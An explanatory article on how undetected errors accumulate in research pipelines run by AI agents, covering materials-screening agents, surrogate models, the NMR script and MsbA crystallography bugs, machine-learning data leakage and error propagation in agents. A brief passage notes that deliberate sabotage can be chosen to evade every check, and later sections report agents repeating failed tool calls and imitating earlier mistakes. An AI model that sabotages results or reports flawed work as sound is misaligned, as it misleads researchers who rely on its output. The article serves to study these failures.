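# Silent error accumulation in AI-automated research that relies on cheap approximations

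## Cheap approximations and automated research

Silent error accumulation is the build-up of undetected mistakes over a chain of research steps. A mistake is silent when it yields a plausible result and triggers none of the checks in use. It accumulates when later steps rely on that result, or when a search through many results tends to select those that a mistake has inflated. Computational scientists have long faced this problem because most of them work with approximations, such as quick calculations in place of slow ones, small systems in place of large ones, and scores in place of judgements. The problem matters more now that AI systems run whole chains of such steps with little human direction.

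### A screening pipeline

*An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAMS, a research agent, which is an AI system that plans and carries out research using tools, code and experiments, with little human direction. The team used DREAMS to look for metal-organic frameworks that capture carbon dioxide from wet flue gas, the damp exhaust of burning fuel. These frameworks are porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms into a scaffold. Crystallographic databases hold more than 100,000 of them. Only about 1% of the structures in the study came from work on carbon dioxide capture, and no laboratory could test the rest one by one.

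The agent first retrieved over 400,000 papers and linked them to crystal structures in two databases. It then ran up to five automatic validity checks on each structure, and 64,071 structures from the larger database passed. The rest of the search was based on the hypothesis that a framework with little attraction for water would keep taking up carbon dioxide in damp gas. The researchers supplied the goal, and the agent turned it into a series of filters with numerical thresholds, which the researchers reviewed before anything ran.

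Simple rules about pore size and metal content first narrowed the candidates to 6,999 structures. The agent then estimated how strongly each material attracts each gas at very low pressure, which left 638. It used Widom insertion, a quick simulation that places single test molecules at random points in an empty framework and averages over their energies. Next came grand canonical Monte Carlo simulation, a slower method that fills each framework with a mixture of carbon dioxide and nitrogen by inserting, moving and removing molecules at random. Eleven structures met the thresholds for this step. The agent simulated an industrial capture process for these, ranked the results, and summarised what the original papers reported about making the best ones. Other agents have also written the research paper, as Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) note in *Materials research with a general-purpose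 agent*.

A research pipeline is a series of steps like this one, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Those results, such as the list of 638 structures, are called intermediate results. The Monte Carlo simulation started from that list, so it could not recover any of the 6,361 frameworks that Widom insertion had removed. CALF-20, a material already in commercial use for carbon capture, also failed the Widom step because it attracts too much water, and Chen and colleagues kept it in the study only as a benchmark. Later simulations partly supported the filter. In fully saturated gas, CALF-20 lost nearly all of its carbon dioxide uptake, while the frameworks that had passed the filter kept over 93% of theirs. But CALF-20 performed well up to about 70% relative humidity, so for a plant with drier exhaust, the same threshold would have excluded a material that works.

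Each approximation replaces a reference calculation, meaning a slower, more trusted calculation, experiment or observation. The same method can be both a reference and an approximation. Monte Carlo simulation is the reference for Widom insertion, but it is also a stand-in for methods that follow molecules as they move. In one of the eleven finalists, a framework with the database code SOYZOY, Monte Carlo simulation found room for several carbon dioxide molecules in the cavities. But that method places molecules directly in a cavity without simulating how they get there. When the agent ran molecular dynamics, which tracks the motion of the atoms over time, the openings between the cavities stayed so narrow that carbon dioxide may not be able to get in at all.

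### How a surrogate model is made

The molecular dynamics runs in DREAMS relied on a surrogate model, a fast model fitted to imitate a slow calculation or experiment and replace it. This surrogate was a machine-learned potential, which predicts the energies of atoms and the forces between them without a full quantum-mechanical calculation.

To make a surrogate, researchers run the reference calculation on a sample of inputs, fit a fast model (often a neural network) to the results, and then apply the model to new inputs for which nobody has run the reference calculation. Pires and colleagues trained surrogates on Alexandria, a database of about 15 million calculations of crystals that their group built over a decade. The calculations use density-functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing how electrons behave in a material. The surrogates include a machine-learned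 potential that finds the settled arrangement of a crystal's atoms in seconds, and networks that predict properties such as the band gap, which determines what light a semiconductor absorbs. They tested the models on held-out data, which had played no part in building them. The band-gap network's average error was 0.17 electronvolts (eV) when it received only the crystal structure, and 0.08 eV when it also received results from a less computationally demanding DFT calculation.

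An error figure of this sort applies only to inputs that resemble the test data. Suppose someone computes sin *x* at a few points between 0 and 0.5 and uses the line *y* = *x* as a surrogate. The line is never wrong by more than 5% in that range, and testing more points from the range will confirm this. At *x* = 3, however, the line gives 3 when the true value is 0.14, and nothing in the output marks this answer as worse than the others. A neural network can fit far more complicated curves, but it too is constrained only where there are samples. Far from them, its predictions depend on incidental details of the fitting procedure.

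One precaution is to test the surrogate on cases similar to those it will be used for. Pires and colleagues connected their database and models to a general-purpose AI agent and let it work unattended. Before using the machine-learned potential on 50 newly generated crystal structures, the agent confirmed that the potential reproduced the DFT stability of known compounds to within about 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom.

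A surrogate that passes such a test still has the errors of its reference. The network that predicts formation energies, the energy released when a compound forms from its elements, differs from the DFT value by 5.8 meV per atom on average. For sulfides, the DFT value typically differs from the measured one by 83 meV per atom, so a better network would barely improve agreement with experiment. When the researchers asked the agent for an undiscovered compound of barium, zirconium and sulfur, it found a candidate, Ba₄ZrS₆. The candidate's calculated stability implied that a compound chemists have already made should not be stable. The reaction that decides between the two releases only 18 meV per atom. The agent compared that margin with the 83 meV error, treated the question as open and proposed the reaction as a laboratory test.

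### Why science cannot do without them

Mathematics is unusual in that software can verify every step of a proof, as it did in 2026 when AI systems wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In materials science, as Pires and colleagues point out, confirming that a proposed compound is stable takes at least a DFT calculation, and confirming a recipe for it takes a laboratory and often weeks of work. Alexandria also contains more than 400 million candidate structures that the group processed with machine-learned potentials. At a pace of 15 million DFT calculations a decade, processing them with DFT would have taken over 250 years, so the choice is usually between an approximate answer and none.

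An approximation is adequate as long as its error is small compared with the difference that a decision depends on. One of the group's networks predicts how far a compound lies from stability, with an average error of 8.6 meV per atom. That is accurate enough to discard a compound that lies 200 meV above its competitors, but not to decide whether the known barium compound is stable, because the calculated margin there is 7 meV. A pipeline goes wrong when it treats both verdicts as equally firm, which is easy to do because both are recorded as numbers in the same column.

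### Three kinds of stand-in

Surrogate models are the easiest kind of approximation to check because researchers can still run the calculation they replace. When Pires and colleagues asked their agent for a new solar-cell material, it chose Sr₂ZnP₂, for which the network predicted a band gap of 1.63 eV. The researchers then ran the reference calculation and got 1.50 eV, within the expected error. They next asked for a material that is stable in air and moisture. The agent ranked Sr₂ZrCu₂S₅ first and kept a form of SrZrCu₂S₄ as a backup. A more accurate calculation later gave the first choice a gap of 0.98 eV, too small for a solar absorber, and showed that the backup was the better candidate. The agent had warned that the gap was uncertain and recommended this calculation before any experiment. If the pipeline had gone straight to the next step, the warning would have helped only if it had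 been passed on.

A small or simplified system can also stand in for the real one. DREAMS simulated a capture process with dry gas, although the goal was to treat wet flue gas, and the Monte Carlo simulations treated the frameworks as rigid, although their parts rotate. The calculations on Sr₂ZnP₂ assumed a perfect crystal, but half of the zinc sites in the one reported sample were empty. More computing power can't fix these mismatches, because even a flawless calculation would describe the wrong system. The best-known example is in medicine, where around 90% of drugs tested on animals fail in human trials, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. Some psychologists have considered using language models in place of human participants. Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* recounts an experiment in which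 computer scientists put ChatGPT through Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, and 75% of the simulated participants gave shocks of 300 volts or more, much as people had. This match is weak evidence that the model could replace people in a *new* study, since its training text very probably included accounts of the old one.

Finally, researchers can replace a judgement with a score. The score is a proxy, a quantity they measure because the quantity of interest is impractical or impossible to measure. In DREAMS, the agent screened 638 frameworks without an engineer weighing their merits. It multiplied each framework's usable capacity for carbon dioxide by its preference for carbon dioxide over nitrogen, and required a product above 80. For economic cost, Chen and colleagues used two proxies, the energy consumed and the amount of gas captured per kilogram of material in a given time. Which framework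 ranked first depended on the score. ZAWZAA came first on the purity of the captured gas, while YIWBEN came fifth on purity and first on the economic measures. A proxy is harder to check than a surrogate because there may be no reference calculation to run. The closest available check may be the opinion of several experts, or an outcome that is years away.

### What automation changes

Human researchers used all these approximations before any agent did, but they tended to look at the output of one step before starting the next. Pires and colleagues' agent made 45 tool calls in 4 minutes and 20 seconds while searching for the solar-cell material, with nobody reading along. DREAMS has more human oversight, since a researcher sees each plan before it runs and can revise it. Within a plan, however, the software passes intermediate results along, and at the end of a stage the agent itself judges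 whether they look normal.

Checking less often also makes each check harder. Da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, recall the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people who only monitor a machine must deal with its rare, serious failures while losing the practice that would help them do so. Their example is A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley whose developers announced in 2023 that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. Two outside chemists, Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new, and *Nature* later published a correction. Supervisors also can't rely on a good numerical fit alone. Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026), in *From Data to Theory*, found that their agent could return a wrong equation even when the fit appeared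 strong.

Automation also raises the number of candidates, because an agent has little reason to stop at a few dozen when each trial takes seconds. The share that anyone examines closely shrinks accordingly. In DREAMS, it was 11 of 64,071 structures, or about one in 5,800. An agent can even use the surrogate's predictions to choose what to try next. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery* (2025) describes one such system, LLMatDesign, in which a language model revised its proposals in response to a surrogate's predictions.

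Automated systems also reuse results before anyone has read them. DREAMS added 3,919 new structures to its own database from a single instruction, and later searches will find them there. Pires and colleagues' agent has access to a record of rejected candidates so that it does not propose the same one twice. This saves time, but it also means that a wrong rejection may never be reviewed. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries about a longer loop, in which developers train new AI models on literature that contains flawed results from earlier models, and those flaws then shape the next round of hypotheses. Jeannot argues this from the structure of such pipelines and does not measure how often it happens.

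### How much research AI systems now do

The most detailed figures come from AI companies and concern research on AI itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI said its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

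Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Claude leads work, in this measure, when it does most of it under high-level human instructions and supervision. *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* (杨) reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured, and that the share it led had been below 1% in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

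University scientists delegate less. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests.

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably try to do what people want. AI systems are taking over the work of making AI more capable, and Transformer reports that safety researchers and executives doubt people alone could keep up with that work or supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Companies therefore want to automate alignment research.

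## What makes an error silent

How far people can trust automated research depends on which mistakes its checks would miss. A plausible but wrong result is a silent error if the checks in use don't catch it. Checks include anything that could stop or change a result, such as an error message, a statistic that journals expect, or a colleague who finds a number odd. The same mistake can therefore be silent in one laboratory and obvious in another. Suppose a faulty program adds three degrees to every thermometer reading. A laboratory that measures the boiling point of pure water each morning will notice within a day, but one that doesn't may record normal-looking temperatures for years.

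A crash is not silent, because the program stops and leaves no result to build on. Random noise leaves a result, but it makes repeated measurements scatter, so researchers can estimate the noise from the scatter and reduce it by averaging. Averaging cannot remove the three extra degrees, which are the same every time, and only makes the wrong value look more precise. An approximation error is not silent if researchers know its typical size and allow for it. Pires and colleagues' agent allowed for it when it left open whether the known barium compound is stable. The same inaccuracy would have been silent in a pipeline with no record of the typical error.

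Fabrication and sabotage can also pass every check, but they involve deliberate deception. A saboteur who knows the checks can choose a mistake that avoids them all. Nobody chooses where an honest mistake occurs, so a check designed for another purpose may happen to catch it.

### A chemistry script that depended on the computer

In 2014, the chemists Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a guide to identifying small molecules by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), along with Python scripts that automate part of the work. NMR measures how atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field. The response of each nucleus, called its chemical shift, depends on the atoms around it. To identify a new compound, chemists calculate the shifts expected for each candidate structure and look for the candidate whose shifts best match the measured ones.

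Many molecules switch between several shapes, called conformers, so the calculated shift has to be an average over them. Lower-energy conformers are more common, so they count for more. A conformer whose energy is Δ*E* above the lowest gets a weight proportional to exp(−Δ*E*/*RT*), where *R* is the gas constant and *T* the temperature. Suppose a molecule has two conformers that differ by 1 kilocalorie per mole. At 25 °C their weights are 84% and 16%. If the common one has a shift of 170 parts per million (ppm) and the rare one 175, the average is 170.8. If a program pairs each energy with the other conformer's shift, the average is 174.2. Both averages are ordinary values, so a reader can't spot the error from the result alone.

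The published script could make this mistake. For each conformer, one file holds the energy and another holds the shifts. Willoughby's *nmr-data_compilation.py* (copy posted in 2019) sorts the file names into a list for energies and a list for shifts, then pairs the entries by position. This works only if both lists are in the same order. As ChemistryViews explains, the script left the ordering to the operating system, and Linux can order the files in a directory differently from Windows. The script also extracts each conformer's number from the file names, but it never compares the numbers in the two lists. It prints that it "successfully performed the Boltzmann weighting", the technical name for this kind of average, whether or not the pairs are correct.

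The fault was also hard for programmers to see. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-17514*, an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, Python's documentation before 2016 could lead a reader to think that the function for listing files also sorts them. Willoughby said that the operating system had sorted the files properly six years earlier, as Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* reports. The script gave correct results on macOS Mavericks, released in 2013, and wrong ones on macOS Mojave, released in 2018, so a user could introduce the error just by upgrading macOS.

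In the summer of 2019, Philip Williams's group at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa was preparing to publish the structures of several compounds from cyanobacteria. The University of Hawaiʻi's *UH team finds NMR computation glitch* (2019) recounts that a graduate student, Yuheng Luo, tried to verify the calculated data. His values did not match the group's earlier ones. Students then ran the script on their own computers and got different results on different operating systems, according to Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*. From the same data, the script gave 173.2 on Windows 10 and macOS Mavericks, 172.7 on macOS Mojave, and 172.4 on Ubuntu 16. Rui Sun, the chemist supervising Luo, traced the difference to the order of the files.

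Even a gap of less than 1 ppm can matter, because each of the Hawaiʻi compounds has eight possible three-dimensional arrangements that are barely distinguishable by NMR, as Chemistry World points out. The gap could be larger in other molecules, since the script can mismatch any two conformers. Williams told Vice that if the error led chemists to the wrong structure, others might spend their time synthesising the wrong compound as a possible cancer drug.

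By then the script had been circulating for five years, and 158 studies had cited the guide. Not all of them had used the script. Rob Keyzers, a chemist in New Zealand who had cited the guide that year, said his group had not. Nobody can tell from the literature how many papers were affected, since chemists rarely report which operating system they used.

The repair needed only a few dozen lines of code. The corrected version of Willoughby, Luo and Sun's *nmr-data_compilation.py* (2019) sorts the files and then compares the conformer numbers in the two lists. If they differ, the program prints a warning and stops, so the mix-up that had been silent for five years would now halt the calculation before it produced a number.

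### An inverted protein structure

In 2001, Geoffrey Chang, a crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute, published the structure of MsbA, a bacterial protein. It was the first structure of a complete ABC transporter, one of a large family of proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes. Some pump antibiotics out of bacteria or chemotherapy drugs out of cancer cells (*A Scientist's Nightmare*, 2006).

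To find such a structure, crystallographers scatter X-rays off a protein crystal, calculate a three-dimensional map of its electrons, and fit the protein's chain of amino acids into the map. The calculation relies partly on small differences that heavy atoms in the crystal cause between paired X-ray measurements. The signs of these differences distinguish the true map from its mirror image. A home-made program in Chang's laboratory swapped the two columns of measurements, which reversed every sign.

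The usual statistics could not reveal this. In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Jeffrey (2009) repeated the mistake on purpose by reversing data from two other proteins. The reversed data had almost the same quality scores as the correct data, because they fit a mirror-image arrangement of the heavy atoms just as well. A crystallographer would still notice in a sharp map that the protein's helices wind the wrong way, but Jeffrey found this very difficult to see at 4.5 ångströms, the resolution of the first MsbA study.

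Chang's team fitted a normal protein chain into the reversed map, so essentially every atom ended up in the wrong place. They also joined the helices in the wrong order, so reflecting the published model would not have repaired it.

One check, the free *R* factor, did give what Jeffrey considered a warning sign. It measures how badly a model fits X-ray measurements held out of the fitting, and for MsbA it was high. The team attributed the high value to disorder in the crystal and modelled the protein as 16 overlapping copies. This can capture real disorder, but it also leaves far fewer measurements for each adjustable number in the model. The free *R* factor fell by seven percentage points, to a value that was not unusual at that resolution. The test was also weaker than it appeared, because the crystal itself contained several copies of the protein in a regular arrangement, so the randomly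 chosen test measurements were related to those used in the fitting.

Chang's group used the program again for other structures, including those of an unrelated transporter called EmrE, and published five papers with the error between 2001 and 2005. Jeffrey found that the earlier structures had also biased how the team interpreted each new map. Some outsiders had doubts from the beginning. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, said in Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why".

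In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published the structure of Sav1866, a related transporter. The review *Structures of ABC transporters* recounts that it cast serious doubt on the MsbA structure. When Chang investigated, he found the swapped columns. He retracted three papers in *Science* that December, and two retractions in other journals followed. The five papers had 729 citations. The biochemist Gregory Petsko wrote, in a column quoted by The Third Bit's *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted*, that other laboratories had been interpreting their own data in terms of the wrong structures for five years.

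### Limits of the definition

Chang's free *R* factor is a difficult case for the definition. His team saw the warning and explained it away, so the error was not silent for them at first. It became silent for their readers once refinement had brought the value into the normal range. A warning in a log file that nobody opens is a different case. The software has detected something, but a check needs a person or program to act on it, so an error that appears only in an unread log still counts as silent. The two cases need different remedies, which are to test the explanation in the first and to route the warning to someone in the second.

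The definition also has to account for faulty methods that give right answers. On Windows 10, the Willoughby-Hoye script paired its files correctly despite a hidden fault in its method. The result contained no error, but the same fault could cause a silent error on another computer, and years of tests on Windows could have missed it. A record of correct answers therefore supports a method only under conditions similar to those in which it produced them. Conversely, a wrong number can leave the conclusion correct, as when a chemical shift is off by 0.8 ppm but the same candidate structure still matches best.

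Plausibility is the least precise part of the definition because it depends on what researchers expect to see. A result that a sceptic would reject at once may seem reasonable to someone who hoped for it. This matters most for errors that make results look better than they are.

### Data leakage

Data leakage is a well-studied silent error in machine learning. It occurs when information from the test data reaches the model or influences the choice of model, which makes the measured accuracy too high.

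Suppose researchers have 1,000 medical scans, five from each of 200 patients, and want a model that can diagnose a disease in new patients. They set aside 200 scans at random for testing and train the model on the other 800. Nearly every test scan then comes from a patient who also has scans in the training data. Suppose the model recognises the patient in half of the test scans and repeats the diagnosis it saw in training, and is right 60% of the time on the rest. Its measured accuracy is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. It can't recognise new patients, so its accuracy on them is 60%. Setting aside all the scans from 40 patients would also have given 200 test scans, but the measured accuracy would have been about 60%. The random split produces no error message, and no scan appears in both sets.

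*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes eight types of leakage, including this one, which affected a study of tissue images. Some researchers have no separate test data, or estimate missing values from the training and test data together. Others give the model information it would not have in real use. One study, for example, predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it. A test set can also be easier than the problem the researchers make claims about. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

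Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. These reviews found leakage in all 17 fields they covered, affecting 294 papers. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its last update in May 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their total as a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews examined only the text of papers and not the code. The total can't give a rate for science as a whole, because reviewers chose which fields and papers to examine. The proportion of affected papers also varies widely, from 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in a review of law. Leakage is familiar enough that auditors also test AI research systems for it.

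Kapoor and Narayanan also examined attempts to predict civil wars. Their search found 124 papers, of which 12 reported a proper test and shared their full code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and these were the only four that reported that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three cases. In the fourth, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. All four papers had appeared in leading political science journals, and according to the Princeton page, nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers.

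Twelve papers are a small sample, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a 2024 post on their AI Snake Oil newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan write that researchers tend to assume they have made a mistake and start adjusting their model when it performs badly, but tend to believe the result when it performs well. The civil war papers reported scores well above 0.9, which Kapoor and Narayanan call "facially impossible" for such a problem.

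Checking disappointing results more closely than pleasing ones would bias the literature even if errors were equally likely to help or hurt a result. Suppose 100 analyses contain errors, half of which make the result look better and half worse. If researchers find 80% of the errors behind disappointing results but only 20% of those behind pleasing ones, 10 unflattering errors and 40 flattering ones remain, so four out of five remaining errors favour the hypothesis. Some errors also flatter results far more often than they hurt them. Leakage nearly always raises the score, and a weak baseline, meaning a poor rival method, makes a new method look good by comparison. The percentages here are only an illustration, and Kapoor and Narayanan's account of how researchers react comes from their own observation.

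### The argument that science corrects itself

All these errors were found, which could suggest that the system works. Williams told Vice that the process of science had "worked exactly as it's supposed to", and Higgins called the Chang retractions "a positive reflection on science". Correction was quick once someone had found the cause. Williams and Sun wrote to the script's authors in late July 2019 and, with their encouragement, had published a corrected version by October. Chang's retraction in *Science* appeared about three months after Dawson and Locher's paper.

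Finding the cause took about five years in both cases, however, and depended on luck. Luo was checking the calculation deliberately, but he would have confirmed a wrong value if his computer had listed the files in the same order as the earlier one. Dawson and Locher were studying a different protein. Neither discovery came from a planned comparison of independent programs, such as Les Hatton's comparison of seismic software. Automation could make lucky discrepancies rarer, because research agents often run code in identical copies of one software environment. This makes results easier to reproduce, but any error in the environment can recur in every copy.

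The known cases are also a biased sample, because people can describe a silent error only after someone has found it. Two successes therefore can't be used to estimate how many errors remain. Kapoor and Narayanan are much more pessimistic than Williams. They write in their 2024 post that self-correction is "practically nonexistent in our experience", and that after a study fails to replicate, only 3% of the articles citing it mention the failed attempt. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a failed replication does not always mean that the original was wrong. But even clear errors in prominent journals can last. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone discovered leakage in it.

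A published error can keep the evidence against it from being published. While Chang's structures were still accepted, a number of scientists could not publish results that seemed to contradict them, according to Petsko, who knew of at least one researcher who was denied a grant for this reason. Reviewers were comparing new data with the best structure available, which is normally a sensible check, but here the structure was wrong and the check counted against correct results. Kapoor and Narayanan have heard similar complaints from researchers in fields with uncorrected leakage, who say they can't publish sound models because their scores are lower than the inflated ones already in print.

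## How errors grow from one step to the next

The swapped columns in Chang's laboratory led his team to one wrong structure, which then biased how they read the data for the next structures. A later step can enlarge an error in an intermediate result, pass it on unchanged or shrink it, so the same mistake may ruin one pipeline's results and disappear in another.

### A chain of independent steps

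In the simplest model, a pipeline has *n* steps, and each independently has the same probability *p* of a fatal error, meaning one that makes the conclusion wrong. All *n* steps avoid such an error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one fatal error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, this is about 10% for 5 steps, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in this model, small gains in reliability per step allow much longer chains without an error. With an error rate of 2% per step, the chance of a flawless chain falls to one half after about 34 steps. At 1% this takes about 69 steps, and at 0.1% about 693.

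The model assumes that errors are independent, but a single misreading of the task can make every step wrong. If that were the only possible error and it affected 2% of 50-step chains, the other 98% would succeed, but each failed chain would contain 50 wrong steps that were consistent with one another. The model also assumes that the risk of error stays constant along the chain and that nobody corrects errors. It treats each step as either correct or fatally wrong, whereas errors in numerical work vary in size.

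### How a numerical error grows

Suppose each step adds an error of at most *d* and multiplies the error it receives by at most *L*. Squaring a number, for example, roughly doubles a small percentage error, so *L* is 2, while taking a square root halves it. After one step the error is at most *d*. The next step multiplies this by *L* and adds its own error, which gives *Ld* + *d*. After *n* steps the error is at most

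*d*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹) = *d*(*L*ⁿ − 1)/(*L* − 1),

or simply *nd* when *L* is 1.

If each of 30 steps adds an error of at most 0.1%, the bound on the total error is about 1% when *L* is 0.9, 3% when *L* is 1, and 16% when *L* is 1.1. Doubling the chain to 60 steps hardly changes the bound when *L* is 0.9, because old errors shrink as fast as new ones are added. The bound doubles to 6% when *L* is 1 and rises to about 300% when *L* is 1.1, and an error that large would make the result worthless. A learned simulator that takes its own output as its next input is a chain of this kind, with each time step counting as one step.

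The value of *L* also determines which errors matter most. When *L* is 1.1, the remaining 29 steps multiply an error from the first step by almost 16, so early checks are the most useful. When *L* is 0.9, less than 5% of that error survives to the end, and most of the final error comes from the last few steps.

Researchers seldom know *L*, and it can vary greatly between steps. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers is a common cause of a large *L*. If the true values are 100 and 99, an error of 0.1% in the first becomes an error of 10% in the difference. A pipeline can reduce errors in most of its steps and still magnify them a hundredfold in one.

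### Random errors and biases

The bound describes the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. If the errors are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, they partly cancel. Their variances add, so when *L* is 1, *n* errors of typical size *d* produce a total error of typical size √*n* × *d*. Thirty random errors of 0.1% typically come to about 0.5%, compared with 3% for a constant bias of 0.1% at each step.

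A bias too small to notice in one step can dominate a long chain. Suppose each step has a random error of 0.1% and a constant bias of 0.01%. Someone testing a single step would have to repeat it about 400 times before the bias stood out from the noise. Over *n* steps, the random errors grow to √*n* × 0.1% and the bias to *n* × 0.01%. The two are equal after 100 steps, but after 10,000 the random errors amount to 10% and the bias to 100%.

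Biases sometimes cancel. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high still measures a change in temperature correctly. But searching for the best result can turn random errors into a bias, because the search tends to keep results whose errors made them look better.

### Nine programs for the same seismic data

Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, tracked how disagreement between programs grew through a real pipeline. Companies that look for oil and gas record echoes from underground rock and process them into an image of its layers. The raw recordings usually contain at least as much noise as signal, so they go through about 30 mathematical operations, each applied to the output of the one before. Because rival companies kept their code secret, they had written separate programs for the same published algorithms. This gave Hatton a set of independent programs that would have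 been too expensive to commission for research.

In his experiment T2, which ran from 1990 to 1994, nine commercial packages processed the same data. Each package had around 750,000 lines of code, of which the experiment probably used 150,000. A 46-page document fixed the order of the operations and every setting a user could choose, and the experimenters checked that each company had followed it. The main sequence consisted of 14 published algorithms, and the experimenters compared the results after each one. Another 20 algorithms, whose details varied between companies, ran as side branches.

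After the first operation, which only read the data from tape and converted the number format, the packages agreed to within 0.001%, or about six significant figures, which was as much as their arithmetic allowed. By the fourth comparison the spread was around 8%, and between the sixth and the tenth it was mostly between 30% and 100%. It fell to about 20% at a data compression step, but was back to around 100% by the final comparison, where geologists start to interpret the image and only about one significant figure of agreement remained. The disagreement would have been larger if Hatton had not first corrected for results that were shifted by one or two time samples.

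The nine final images showed different but geologically reasonable rock formations, and none looked broken. Experienced geoscientists from outside the study confirmed that the differences could change conclusions about where oil or gas might be. Some of those conclusions needed accuracy to two or three significant figures. Hatton warned that a company could drill a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place.

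He blamed software faults after ruling out other explanations. The algorithms were published and the settings were fixed, so the methods could have differed only a little. An earlier study had run one seismic package on different computers and found agreement to four significant figures, so rounding was too small to be the cause. The computers would have rounded differently along the way, so their agreement also suggests that the processing did not greatly amplify small errors. The shifted samples were typical of a program that counts from the wrong position in a list.

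When Hatton reported discrepancies to several of the developers, they found a fault in every case, and correcting it made the discrepancy disappear. A single bad package could not explain the results, because the package with results furthest from the rest changed from stage to stage. Hatton's later paper *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* adds that some of the faults were in code that had been used for years, and that the differences were more likely to mislead because they were not random.

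The developers traced only some of the discrepancies, however, so the share caused by software faults is unknown. T2 could also measure only how much the packages disagreed, because nobody knew the true image. The rock was out of reach, and drilling would have disturbed it. The packages could not all have been right, but the comparison could not reveal a mistake common to all nine. Since each package continued from its own output, the spread at any stage mixes new errors with inherited ones. To separate them, Hatton would have had to give all nine packages identical input at every step.

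T2 tested Fortran code written for one industry in the 1990s, so it can't provide an error rate for today's software. Almost twenty years later, Hatton argued that its lessons still held because the same language and testing methods remained in use, but he was reasoning from similarity and had no new measurement. T2 shows that mature commercial code, from companies with quality systems and written testing policies, could lose most of its precision without anyone noticing. The side branches suggest that vague instructions make this worse, as the spread there was two to seven times larger.

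### Language models that see their own mistakes

A language-model agent can pass on errors in a way that seismic software cannot, because it usually rereads its earlier outputs before each new step and may imitate the mistakes in them. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. If a model is wrong by 7 on one turn, every later total is also wrong by 7 unless another mistake cancels it, so *L* is 1. The researchers therefore also scored each update separately, checking whether the model had added the right number to its previous total.

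Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy on individual updates then declined. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The larger this share, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers set the error rate themselves, so harder questions cannot explain the effect.

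Models trained to reason at length before answering did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about equally accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging because current agents mostly run on reasoning models. But a model that does not imitate an old mistake may still have to build on it. In the running-total task, a correct addition to a wrong total gives another wrong total.

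Some agents still respond badly to their own failures. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small-model agents that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. It also cites earlier work in which a model's second attempt failed more often when the first attempt was still in its context than when it started over.

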